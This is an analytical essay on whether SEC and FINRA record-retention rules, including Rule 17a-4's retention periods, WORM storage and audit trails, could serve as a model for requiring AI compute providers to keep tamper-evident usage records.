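# Securities record-retention rules as a model for AI compute records

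## What is an AI compute record, and what must be kept today?

United States securities law requires financial firms to keep records of what they did, often for years, so that investigators can later work out what happened. Three of these requirements cover different kinds of records. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that writes and enforces federal securities rules, applies to broker-dealers, which are firms registered to trade securities for customers or for themselves. FINRA, an industry body overseen by the SEC, examines its member firms for compliance. Rules under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 require auditors of public companies to keep their workpapers, which document their tests, evidence and conclusions, for seven years. Exchanges and brokers must report every order, change, cancellation and trade in US stocks and listed options to a central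 database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that the companies running the computers behind artificial intelligence should keep records of who used how much computing power, and it cites mandatory record keeping in finance and telecommunications as a precedent. The securities mandates are a good model for this only if the retention period fits the delay before anyone asks questions, firms can bear the cost, and the history of enforcement shows that regulators use the records and punish firms that fail to keep them.

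### Compute and how to count it

In AI, "compute" means both processing power and the work it does. Developers use it mainly for training and inference. Training builds a model by having it learn from a very large dataset, which can take months. Inference runs the finished model to answer users. Both happen mostly on AI accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's H100 that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A node is a single computer containing one or more accelerators, a cluster is a group of linked nodes, and data centers house the clusters.

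A compute provider is a company that runs AI chips in data centers and rents them out or uses them itself. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the best-known companies that rent them out. Heim and colleagues also count companies like Meta, which provides computing mainly to its own teams, and argue that an AI company should not be able to escape a rule by labelling its usage as internal.

The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A FLOP count measures a quantity of work, while FLOP per second measures speed. The basic estimate is a multiplication:

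total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilization × seconds of use

Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations, the level above which a 2023 US executive order required reports, would take around 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilization (the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice). That count looks high. Nvidia advertises a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second for a number format common in training, and with that peak about 38,000 chips would be enough at the same utilization. The gap probably comes from the choice of peak figure, one of several difficulties in counting compute.

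A provider can fill in the formula using theoretical estimates or measurements. The theoretical method starts from what the customer had access to and assumes a peak speed and a utilization. For the empirical method, performance counters on accelerators record the instructions executed, and software can track data moving in and out of a chip's memory or between chips. Where the provider has no privileged access to the node, power draw and network traffic provide a rougher estimate. Power draw does not rise linearly with the work done, so each type of device needs its own calibration.

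A customer's total rental limits the size of any single job the customer could have run, so even this crude method lets a regulator rule out most customers without learning anything about their jobs. It fails when a developer splits a model's training between two providers and keeps each part under the threshold. To catch such cases, Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate how fast customers use compute as well as how much they use, since a customer who uses chips at the rate of a reportable run stands out even when the total at one provider is low.

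### What a record could contain

A compute record states how much AI computing took place, on which chips, when and for whom. Suppose a provider records that one customer used 4,096 H100 chips in one building from 3 March to 21 April, at 38% utilization. That comes to about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 at which European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, so the record would not attract attention. But if two other providers hold similar records for the same customer, and all three served one training run, the total is nearly 2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. No single provider could tell this from its own records. Only someone able to compare all three, perhaps years later, would find out.

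A fuller entry would add each chip's identity, the customer's verified identity and the type of job. Some of these fields are far easier for providers to get than others, and some are far more reliable. Heim and colleagues sorted the available data by origin, drawing on interviews and on the privacy policies of six providers, large and small.

| Data | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
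|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it, by spoofing |
| Billing-related technical data | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster-level data | Power consumption, network traffic between nodes | Yes, to monitor and maintain the service | Partly, by modifying the job, probably at a cost in performance |
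| Node-level data | How busy the chip's cores and memory are | Some do, and the tools exist | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Workload-level data | Code, training data, settings | No; providers typically cannot retain or inspect it, by design | Does not arise without collection |

Billing data are the strongest part. A customer can sign up under a false name but cannot easily make 4,096 rented chips look like 40, because the provider owns the machines and wants its money. They do have a hole in them: an invoice needs the type and number of chips and has no need of each chip's identity. (Metering inside the chip itself is one proposed remedy.)

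There is also less reason to trust billing records when the provider and the AI developer are the same company. Internal accounting may still track usage, but no outside party pays or disputes the bill, and the company is keeping records that might embarrass it. The ratings in the table concern falsification by customers. Much of Rule 17a-4 deals with a different problem, falsification by the record keeper.

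Job type is the least reliable field, because providers mostly have to infer it. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to show tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, regular communication among them and little traffic to the outside internet. Software trained on such signals, using an MIT dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, has reached 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Heim and colleagues are rightly wary of the result. Researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, and a 5% error rate is high if each error reaches a regulator as an accusation. Customers who try to disguise their jobs make classification harder still. If a record is meant to last years, these limits are a reason to store the underlying measurements as well as the label, even though they take up more room, because whoever reads them later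 may have better tools.

### How long providers keep what they have

Providers gather this information to bill customers, market new services, keep machines running, detect fraud and abuse, and meet ordinary legal duties such as financial record keeping. They share some of it with other companies for fraud prevention and credit checks, and some with governments that present an enforceable request. Heim and colleagues called record keeping "highly feasible" because it requires providers to keep and organize data, most of which they already collect.

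No common retention period was found. Each provider has its own policy and typically keeps a record for as long as a regulation or business use requires it, after which the provider can delete it.

More exact and recent figures exist for companies that sell access to finished models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which classifies ways to govern AI at the inference stage, compiles them from vendors' documentation as of 22 May 2026. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Customers can instead use an arrangement, subject to approval, that excludes their content from the logs, or another called Zero Data Retention. Google's Vertex AI platform has a standard 90-day retention tier and a 60-day tier for certain designated models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable.

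These are logs of requests to a model, and they make poor compute records. All four vendors in the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) count the tokens in each request, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, which gives a rough proxy for compute. Converting that count to FLOP requires knowing the model's size, which the leading companies generally do not publish. The location data show the region that admitted and routed a request, not the hardware that ran it, and Ansari found no vendor offering a figure for energy per request. Thirty days of retention may be enough to catch an abuser whose account is still active, but it is almost useless to an investigator who first hears of a problem the following year.

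Ansari nonetheless rates token accounting as deployable today. Such ratings assume that the company cooperates, a caveat that applies to any log a company keeps about itself. None of the twenty mechanisms in the classification rates as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### Why a regulator might want the record years later

The main argument for keeping records longer is that they may be needed after an incident. If an AI system causes financial loss or physical harm, investigators need to trace its development and deployment, and courts need to determine who is liable. Heim and colleagues add that a developer breaking the law may not keep adequate records, so the provider's records could be the only adequate ones.

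Regulators may need compute records years after the compute was used. A model can take months to train and may then serve users for years, with harm surfacing late in that period. A regulator may also see a model whose abilities imply a large, unreported training run, and ask providers what they sold, and to whom, over the preceding years. Heim and colleagues compare this to selective tax audits. Providers' records also help to enforce export controls and sanctions, which depend on knowing who the customer really is. Governments can use aggregated records to see who has access to compute, but this requires statistics more than old records, so it lends little support to a long retention period.

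The obvious objection is privacy, which applies more strongly to some records than others. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. Large runs belong to a few companies, and data protection law such as the EU's GDPR mainly protects individuals. Heim and colleagues would let regulators see high-level utilization figures on request but would keep the detailed records confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings required them. On this reasoning, requiring providers to keep records of chip hours for seven years would be much easier to defend than requiring them to keep prompts for that long.

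Another objection is that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. Developers can get more capability at inference by having a model reason longer or by sampling many answers and combining them. According to Ansari, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 in one that uses more compute per question. None of the EU, US or UK training thresholds in the survey attaches any obligation to inference. This objection weakens the case for training thresholds more than the case for records, because a log of chip hours covers both training and inference, provided that the rule requiring the log does not limit it to training runs that customers declare.

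### Duties in force and duties proposed

Most record-keeping provisions in European and Californian AI legislation concern how a system behaved or how its developer managed risk, and only a small part covers compute.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the best-known logging rule. High-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. These systems include those for listed sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Under *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep these logs under the same article as part of the documentation that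 financial services law already requires of them, so some European AI logs will fall under financial record-keeping rules.

These rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their designs change significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by August 2030. The logs are meant to trace how a system functioned, which does not require recording chip hours or FLOP.

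The Act's chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini, comes closer. It has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Article 53 requires a model's provider to draw up technical documentation and keep it current, and Annex XI requires that documentation to include the training time and the computing resources used for training, for example as a number of FLOP. Article 53 doesn't say how many years to keep the documentation, but Article 54 requires companies based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. The documentation is the developer's own summary, so a regulator who doubted the FLOP figure would have to look for the underlying chip and billing records, which belong to the compute provider.

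The 2026 amendments also gave new powers to the AI Office, the body within the European Commission that supervises, among others, AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can order such a company to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. Its power to penalize an infringement lapses five years after the infringement or, if the infringement continues, five years after it stops. A company could lawfully delete a log after six months, four and a half years before that period ends, and a later retention order would not bring the log back.

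The US government began making rules for compute itself, then dropped them. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. It also required US providers to identify foreign customers and report any that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. In early 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed rules to implement these requirements for providers. Ansari lists the order as revoked.

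California's legislators went as far as specifying how many years records should be kept. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, passed both houses in August 2024 but was vetoed on 29 September, according to the Legislature's bill history. It would have applied to anyone operating a cluster with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at their advertised speed. The operator's duties would have begun when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", in the main case one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million.

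Such an operator would have had to obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and contact details, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. For repeat customers, it would have had to validate the information and repeat the assessment before each use. It would also have had to retain the customer's IP addresses with the date and time of each access. It would have had to keep appropriate records of its actions under these provisions "for seven years" and give them to the state's Attorney General on request.

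The seven-year period applied to evidence of customer checks, and chip hours, utilization and FLOP were not on the list. An operator would probably have kept a few such figures, since it could hardly have judged without them whether a customer's usage was sufficient to train a covered model, but the text left that to the operator. The provision also did not specify when the seven years would start, although elsewhere in the bill the seven-year period for employees' internal safety complaints ran from the creation of each disclosure or response. Because a customer's use triggered the duty, a company training models on its own cluster would, on a plain reading, have had no such file to keep.

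Under the bill, developers would have had to keep their unredacted safety protocol, the details of their safety tests and each annual audit report for as long as the model remained available plus five years. If a model stayed available for four years, its developer would have had to keep the protocol until nine years after release, two years longer than cluster operators had to keep their records. The penalties for operators were also light. A first failure to check a customer properly carried a civil penalty of at most $50,000, although that customer's training run could cost more than $100 million.

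## What must a broker-dealer keep under Rule 17a-4, and for how long?

SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker-dealer must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long the firm must keep them. These rules leave much less room for interpretation than California's vetoed bill, which would have left cluster operators to decide which records were appropriate to keep.

Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 both rest on section 17(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. As currently worded in the U.S. Code's *Records and reports*, the section requires exchanges, brokers and dealers to "make and keep for prescribed periods" the records that the SEC prescribes in the public interest or to protect investors. Congress left the SEC to decide which records to require and how long they must be kept. The SEC adopted Rule 17a-3 in November 1939, according to its *Supporting Statement* (2022) for that rule, but its *3235-0279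 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025), for Rule 17a-4, dates both rules to 1940. The SEC based the list of records in Rule 17a-3 on exchanges' existing rules and on what prudent firms already did.

In 1996 Congress barred the states from imposing their own record-keeping rules on broker-dealers, and in 2001 the SEC added to its list of required records those that state examiners needed to look for abusive selling at branch offices. The additions took effect on 2 May 2003, according to FINRA's *Notice to Members 01-80*.

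Rule 17a-4 also covers material that no rule requires a firm to create, such as emails, bank statements and written agreements. For example, a firm need not send emails about its business, but it must keep copies of any it does send.

### The periods and what starts them

The government's online edition of federal regulations carries the current text of both rules, in eCFR's *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* and eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. These are the main classes as of mid-2026:

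| Records | Minimum period | Event that starts the clock | Easily accessible for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily record of trades and of cash and securities moving in and out (the "blotter"); ledgers; record of positions held | 6 years | None stated | First 2 years |
| Order tickets, trade confirmations, customer complaints | 3 years | None stated | First 2 years |
| Business communications, written agreements, bank statements | 3 years | None stated | First 2 years |
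| Terms for opening and maintaining a customer's account | 6 years | Closing of the account | Not specified |
| Customer's identity, finances and investment objectives | 6 years | Closing of the account or a change to the information, whichever is earlier (see below) | Whole period |
| Employees' applications and disciplinary history | 3 years | End of employment and of any other connection with the firm | Whole period |
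| Compliance and supervision manuals | 3 years | End of the manual's use | Whole period |
| Reports used to spot unusual activity in customer accounts | 18 months | Date of the report | Whole period |
| Articles of incorporation, minute books, registration documents | Life of the firm and any successor | No clock | Not specified |

For the largest classes of records, the rule sets how long firms must keep them but not when the period starts. The natural reading is that it runs from the day the firm makes or receives the record. The rule is explicit about this for Form CRS, the summary of services and fees given to retail investors, which firms must keep for six years after creating it. Starting the period at creation works for a record of a single event, such as a trade, but it would let a firm destroy a customer's identity details while the customer was still trading.

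The rule awkwardly starts the six-year retention period for identity details at the earlier of the account's closing and the date the information was "collected, provided, replaced, or updated". Read literally, that means the day of collection, because a firm always collects the details before the account closes. The SEC's 2025 summary of the provision leaves out "collected" and "provided". Under that summary, the six years run from closing or from the date of a change, which makes more sense because Rule 17a-3 requires firms to keep the account record current.

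### Why three years and six?

The SEC has explained why it requires firms to keep some records for more than three years, but not why it chose six years. Under federal paperwork guidelines, an agency must justify any retention period longer than three years. In its 2025 filing, the SEC said that regulators need the longer periods to have enough time for thorough inspections and investigations, and that budget constraints limit them to examining firms and their offices periodically. It also said that some documents, such as a firm's founding papers, never become obsolete.

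This is a reason to keep records for longer than the gap between examinations, and an AI regulator could apply it directly. If inspectors visited a compute provider every four years and it kept logs for only three, they could not check one year in every four. But the filing does not explain why the SEC chose six years over five or seven, and it gives no reason for the three-year period. It also does not explain why firms need to keep an order ticket only half as long as the blotter entry for the same trade, when an examiner who arrives late would want both. The SEC may have followed custom in setting the periods, since it based its list of records on existing practice, but the filings mention existing practice only in connection with the list.

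### Who holds the records and how fast they must appear

Firms keep the records themselves until an examiner asks for them, rather than sending them to a central database such as the Consolidated Audit Trail. This limits how much customer information the government holds, but it depends on firms keeping the records. The SEC argues that without the rule, it could not determine whether a firm that chose to keep no records had obeyed the law.

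Registered firms, which numbered 3,298 in August 2025, are responsible for keeping the records. A firm remains responsible even if it hires an outside company to store them. If it stops trading or gives up its registration, it must still keep its records for the rest of each required period. Many small brokers pass customers' trades to a larger firm for clearing (the exchange of cash for securities), and they don't have to make or keep copies of the transaction records that the clearing firm already holds.

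When the SEC asks for a required record, the firm must "furnish promptly" a legible, true, complete and current copy. The rule does not define "promptly" as a number of hours. The standard is stricter for records in electronic systems. Firms must be ready at all times to provide these records immediately to the SEC, self-regulatory organizations such as FINRA, and state regulators.

The rule has no general definition of "easily accessible", but FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025) defines it for branch offices. A branch may hold its own records if the firm agrees to send them, or copies, to the main office within 36 hours of a regulator's request. The same condition applies to foreign branches, and the host country's law must not prevent the firm from meeting it. A similar condition would matter a good deal for compute providers, whose data centers are often in countries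 with their own rules on exporting data.

Rule 17a-3 requires each office to list the people who can explain, without delay, what types of records it keeps and what they contain, because producing a file quickly is of limited use if nobody can interpret it. The firm must keep that list for six years so that an examiner can find out who was responsible for explaining the records at the time.

### One order, eight deadlines

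Suppose a customer opens an account on 2 June 2025. On 2 March 2026 the broker recommends a stock by email, and the customer replies with an order for 200 shares. The firm buys them that day, and the trade settles on 3 March. The firm updates the customer's address on 15 September 2028, and the account closes on 30 June 2031.

In the table, we assume that each retention period starts when the firm makes the record, unless the rule names another event. For identity details, we use the SEC's interpretation of when the period starts.

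| Record | What it contains | Firm may destroy it from |
|---|---|---|
| Report flagging unusual activity, if the firm ran one that day | The pattern that caught the firm's attention | 2 September 2027 |
| Order ticket | Terms, times of receipt and entry, price, who took the order | 2 March 2029 |
| Emails and trade confirmation | The recommendation, the customer's reply, notice of the purchase | 2 March 2029 |
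| Blotter entry for the purchase | Account, stock, quantity, price, date, seller | 2 March 2032 |
| Entry in the customer's ledger | The purchase and the charge to the account | 2 March 2032 |
| Position record at settlement | Who holds the shares and where they are | 3 March 2032 |
| Account record with the old address | Identity, income, net worth, objectives | 15 September 2034 |
| Final account record and account-opening terms | The same, as they stood at closing | 30 June 2037 |

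These are minimum periods under Rule 17a-4 alone, and a lawsuit or another rule may oblige the firm to keep some records longer. A single purchase leaves records with retention deadlines almost ten years apart, and the most detailed evidence of what happened is among the first the firm may discard.

An investigator in 2030 could still learn from the firm's required records that the customer bought 200 shares, and at what price. But the order ticket, which showed when the firm received the order and who took it, might be gone. Without those details, it would be hard to show that the broker had bought the stock for the firm before buying it for the customer. If the customer complained in April 2029, the firm would have to keep a record of the complaint for three years, but it could already have deleted the order ticket and emails.

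A firm may discard its records of orders that never result in a trade even sooner. Rule 17a-3 requires a ticket for every order, "whether executed or unexecuted", including any changes and cancellation, but the blotter lists only completed purchases and sales. After three years, a firm need not have any record of an order that the customer withdrew, which is unfortunate because some forms of market manipulation consist of placing orders and cancelling them.

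### What falls outside the rule

Rule 17a-4 does not require firms to keep everything that passes through their computers. In 2022, the SEC amended the rule to let firms store records in systems that log every change. Commenters had asked whether those logs had to cover drafts and intermediate versions. In *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), the SEC replied that they had to cover only the final records that the rules require, and it deleted a reference to "interim iterations" from its proposed text.

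Its example was the blotter, the daily record of all transactions that Rule 17a-3 requires. A firm's system may update the underlying information as each trade comes in, but the firm must preserve the daily record and need not log each update. However, if an employee emails a draft to a colleague and it concerns the firm's business, the draft probably counts as an inter-office communication, and the three-year period applies to it.

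The rule mostly does not cover spoken communications. For dealers in certain derivatives called security-based swaps, it treats some recordings of phone calls as communications that the firm must keep, but the SEC explains that this covers only calls about the swap business that the dealer has chosen to record. If the broker in the example had recommended the stock over the phone, there might have been no emails to keep.

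The gap between a daily record and the data it summarizes would be far wider for AI chips. The customer in the earlier example rented 4,096 H100s from 3 March to 21 April. If the provider read one performance counter on each chip every second, it would collect about 17 billion readings over those 49 days. Daily totals of the customer's chip hours would fit in about 50 lines. Under a compute rule modelled on the blotter, the provider would have to keep only those 50 lines and could delete the readings each night.

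The daily totals would be enough for billing and a rough upper limit on FLOP, but not for checking the provider's utilization figure or job label years later, even if the required record included both.

The 18-month provision for reports on unusual activity offers a possible middle course. A firm does not have to keep these reports if it can promptly recreate them on request. If it has changed its computer system and can no longer reproduce a report in the original format, it may run the report on the new system but must attach an explanation of each change that affected the result. If it cannot reproduce the report in any format, it must hand over the parameters it used at the time and a record of how often it ran the report.

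A compute provider could treat its job labels the same way, keeping the classifier's version and settings and running it again when a regulator asks. But this works only while the provider still has the readings. For a rerun to remain possible for several years, a compute rule would have to include the readings among the required records and specify how often the provider must take them.

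## How does Rule 17a-4 guard records against alteration and deletion?

A retention period is of little use if the firm can quietly edit a record before anyone asks for it. In 1997 the SEC required firms that kept records electronically to store them so that nobody could change or erase them until the period ended. This is usually called WORM storage, for "write once, read many". Since 2023 firms have also been able to use the audit-trail alternative, a system that allows changes but logs each one and can recreate the original.

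### From optical disks to software locks

Brokers began storing records on optical disks in 1993, after SEC staff wrote that they could do so under certain conditions. A laser permanently burned a pattern into a metallic film on the disk. The SEC's *Reporting Requirements for Brokers or Dealers* (1997) turned this permission into a rule. Commenters wanted to use optical tape and other media too, so the SEC allowed any medium that preserved records "exclusively in a non-rewriteable, non-erasable format".

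A firm that stored records electronically also had to number its disks, mark them with the retention period and store a duplicate of each record separately. It needed an audit system that tracked the entry of new records and additions to old ones, though it did not have to log people who only read them. The firm had to notify its examining authority (now FINRA for most firms) before using electronic storage, and at least 90 days before using anything other than optical disks.

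In 1993, SEC staff did not let firms store order tickets on optical disks, because forged or altered handwriting is harder to spot in a scanned image. The SEC dropped that exclusion in 1997, since microfilm had caused few problems since 1970 and many larger firms already entered most orders by computer. But the concern was sound, because a permanent disk also preserves tickets that were forged before they were scanned.

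By 2003 vendors were selling systems built on ordinary magnetic disks, which a computer can normally overwrite. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) accepted such systems if they had a lock that nobody could turn off. In one design, the system stores an expiry date with each record. Until that date, codes built into the hardware and software stop anyone from changing or deleting the record. After that date, the firm may delete the record and reuse the space. Within weeks, the storage company EMC (2003) cited the SEC's interpretation to promote Centera, its disk-based system. In 2019 the SEC also accepted locks that work through software alone.

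The SEC rejected passwords and approval procedures as a substitute because they make tampering less likely but not impossible. It also rejected systems that only take a "finger print" of a record's content. A changed fingerprint would reveal that someone had altered the record, but the original would be gone.

If someone sets a time lock to three years for a record that must be kept for six, the system will allow its deletion three years early. The SEC therefore wanted senior managers to approve the settings, and advised firms to have the system keep a record permanently if nobody entered a period. Firms also had to be able to hold records past their expiry date, for example after receiving a subpoena.

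### Why firms ended up with two systems

In February 2003, the Securities Industry Association complained to the SEC that its format rules imposed storage requirements on electronic records that paper records did not face (SIA 2003). The association cited a 2000 federal law under which an electronic record satisfies a retention requirement if it is accurate and accessible. The SEC had already concluded in 2001 that its rule was consistent with that law.

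Firms later objected mainly to having to keep duplicate records. A broker's working systems change with every trade, but WORM records cannot be changed, so many firms copied their records into a separate WORM system that they used for nothing else. American Funds Distributors, a fund company's brokerage arm, told the SEC that it moved many records this way into a system that was harder to use. The investment company Fidelity said that examiners typically asked for customized extracts from the working systems because the WORM copies were hard to search.

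The SEC acknowledged that its staff typically did not ask for the WORM copy unless they suspected alteration. Such cases are the main reason to have a locked copy, so its light use is weak evidence that it was worthless. The complaint does support the narrower conclusion that one system could do both jobs if it reliably kept the originals.

In 2017 five trade associations petitioned the SEC for a looser standard, modelled on one that the futures markets regulator had adopted that year, which would have required only "appropriate systems and controls" to keep records authentic and reliable. The SEC declined, partly because the phrase might add nothing to firms' existing duties and partly because it gave no specific result to test. Under the audit-trail alternative, an examiner can pick a record that someone has changed and ask for the original, and the firm fails if it can't produce it. A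 rule for AI compute records could use the same test.

### What the audit trail must contain

The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide for small firms, gives 3 May 2023 as the deadline for brokers to comply with the October 2022 amendments. Firms could keep using WORM, switch to an audit trail, or use both. The SEC expected that WORM might still suit records such as emails, which do not need to be changed once sent.

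Suppose an order ticket for 200 shares shows that the firm received the order at 10:02, and the next day a clerk changes the time to 10:07. The rule's current text, in eCFR, requires the system to keep the following for as long as it must keep the ticket:

- every modification or deletion of the ticket or any part of it, here the change from 10:02 to 10:07;
- the date and time of each action that created, modified or deleted it;
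- the identity of the person who acted, if there was one;
- any other information needed to show that the record is authentic and to recreate the original.

The words "if there was one" are there because a comment pointed out that the actor is often an automated process. When the actor is a person, an identifier that leads to their name is enough. In a WORM system, the clerk could not change the first ticket and would have to store a corrected one beside it. Firms that use WORM must still keep the older kind of audit system, which tracks entries and changes, and must preserve its results for as long as the records themselves.

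### Checks, copies and formats

The electronic system must automatically verify that its processes for storing and retaining records are complete and accurate. This catches a file that the system cut short or corrupted while storing it, but not one that was already false when it arrived.

The SEC first proposed that every firm run a full backup system. Commenters replied that firms could achieve redundancy in other ways, and one pointed out that requiring a second system undermined the aim of letting firms keep a single set of records. The final rule allows either a backup system or another arrangement that gives at least as much access. Commenters also noted that two copies in the same place could be lost together. The SEC agreed that the rule may require some distance between them but did not specify how much.

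Firms must be able to produce a record, and its audit trail if it has one, both in a form that a person can read and in a "reasonably usable electronic format". One commenter wanted to offer only one of the two, but the SEC insisted on both because examiners cannot easily sort or search a printout of a huge spreadsheet, and an examiner who wants a single document on the spot may prefer paper. The SEC declined to list acceptable formats in case they became obsolete. Firms must also keep the information needed to find a record in the system up to date.

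The amendments removed the requirements to notify the examining authority in advance and to provide a statement that the storage met the rule's conditions. No commenter opposed the change. A firm can switch from WORM to an audit trail without telling the SEC. This saves paperwork, but the first outsider to look at the system may be an examiner who already needs records from it.

### Who promises access

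Since 1997 the rule had required any firm that kept some of its records only in electronic form to find a third party able to download them. The third party signed an undertaking to help regulators and to download a record if the firm failed to produce a readable copy. Firms complained that giving an outsider access to client information created a security risk, so the SEC proposed in 2021 to have a senior officer of the firm sign instead. FINRA was concerned about the change because it could get records directly from the third party when a firm refused to hand them over.

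The final rule lets a firm either keep using an unaffiliated third party or designate an executive officer who can access the records, personally or through one of up to three specialists. The officer can also name up to two deputies but remains responsible. This compromise works better for a disorganized firm than for a dishonest one. The undertaking makes a named executive accountable, but a firm that intends to obstruct an investigation is unlikely to have chosen a third party, which would let FINRA obtain the records without the firm's cooperation.

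A separate undertaking applies to outside companies that hold a broker's records. It dates from 1977, when the SEC could not always get the records of brokers in financial trouble. A service company might refuse to release them until the broker paid its bills. The traditional version commits the company to let the SEC examine the records and to supply hard copies promptly. Cloud companies said they could not promise this, because their customers often encrypt the files and control access to them. The SEC replied that a cloud company can still block access, since it runs the servers.

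The SEC wrote an alternative for cloud storage that is available only if the broker can access its records without the cloud company's help. The company acknowledges that the records belong to the broker. It also promises to help regulators, and any trustee liquidating a failed broker, as far as it is able and not to impede them. The SEC also stated that a contract allowing a storage company to withhold or delete records over unpaid fees is inconsistent with the rule.

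SIFMA, the trade body that succeeded the Securities Industry Association, has since asked the SEC to abolish the undertaking that outside companies must sign. SIFMA argues in its letter that the SEC has "rarely – if ever" used it to get a broker's documents, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*. It also argues that many providers will not sign, which deters brokers from using more secure cloud services, according to a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn. The second argument is stronger, since rare use proves little about a promise that matters mostly when a broker collapses or stops cooperating.

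These are the threats that each safeguard covers:

| Safeguard | Threat it covers | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| WORM | Anyone, including an insider with a password, changing or deleting a stored record early | The firm sets too short a period |
| Audit trail | Mistaken or dishonest edits in a working system | Someone edits both the record and the log |
| Automatic verification | Errors and losses while saving | The system faithfully saves a false record |
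| Backup or other redundancy | Disk failure, power cuts, disasters | Both copies contain the same false record |
| Officer's or third party's undertaking | A firm that cannot or does not produce its records | The officer sides with the firm |
| Cloud company's undertaking | A storage company that blocks access | The broker has lost the key to encrypted files |

The safeguard in the last row would be much weaker for AI compute. Amazon is an outsider to a broker whose records it stores, but it would probably keep its own compute records on its own servers, so it would be promising not to obstruct access to its own records. A software lock has a similar weakness, because it is harder to believe that nobody can turn the lock off when the company bound by it also built it.

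### What neither option proves

Neither WORM storage nor an audit trail shows that a record was true when it entered the system, or that the firm recorded everything it should have. If a compute provider rents out 4,096 chips but records only 40, a WORM system will preserve the incorrect figure until the retention period ends.

Another weakness of the audit-trail alternative is that the firm runs the log that is supposed to expose its own changes. The SEC designed this option to give the same level of protection as WORM, and it also requires that the firm can still produce the original record. But the rule does not require firms to lock the log or give anyone outside a copy. An administrator who controls both the records and the log could alter both and leave a consistent file. Many firms probably guard against this with passwords and divided responsibilities, which resemble the controls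 that the SEC refused to accept in 2003 because they only reduce the risk.

### A hash chain with three entries

Cryptographic logging deals with this problem by making later changes visible to an outsider. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns data of any length into a short number. The same data always give the same number, and a small change to the data almost always gives a different one. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

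new hash = H(previous hash, new entry)

A toy version multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the day's chip hours, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new hash. The first entry has no previous hash, so it uses zero. The customer with 4,096 chips uses 98,304 chip hours in a full day. On 4 March, 96 of the chips are out of service, so the total falls to 96,000.

| Day | Chip hours | Previous hash | Sum before dividing by 997 | Hash |
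|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 98,304 | 0 | 98,304 | 598 |
| 4 March | 96,000 | 598 | 31 × 598 + 96,000 = 114,538 | 880 |
| 5 March | 98,304 | 880 | 31 × 880 + 98,304 = 125,584 | 959 |

Now the provider changes the second entry from 96,000 to 9,600. A checker repeats the calculation for 4 March and gets 222, but the file still has 880. To hide the mismatch, the provider replaces 880 with 222. This causes a new mismatch on 5 March, where the checker now gets 501 but the file has 959. The provider replaces 959 with 501, and the whole file is consistent again.

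A chain that stays with the provider is therefore poor protection, since a computer can quickly recalculate years of entries. But if the provider had to send the latest hash to a regulator each evening, the regulator would have received 959 on 5 March. If the provider later handed over a file ending in 501, the regulator would know that someone had rewritten it. The regulator could also tell if the provider had cut off the last entry, because the shortened chain would pass every internal check but end in 880 instead of 959. The provider could still rewrite any entries made since it last sent a hash, which would be up to a day's entries on a daily schedule or an hour's on an hourly one.

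The toy function is far too weak for real use, because changing 96,000 to 96,997 would leave every hash unchanged. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose results can have up to 78 digits, which makes it impractical to find two entries with the same hash. They also hash the date, the customer and the rest of the record along with the chip hours.

The regulator can hold these hashes without holding the records, which would reduce the privacy problem but not remove it. A day's chip hours can take only so many values, so someone who knew everything else in the entry could try each value until the hash matched. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

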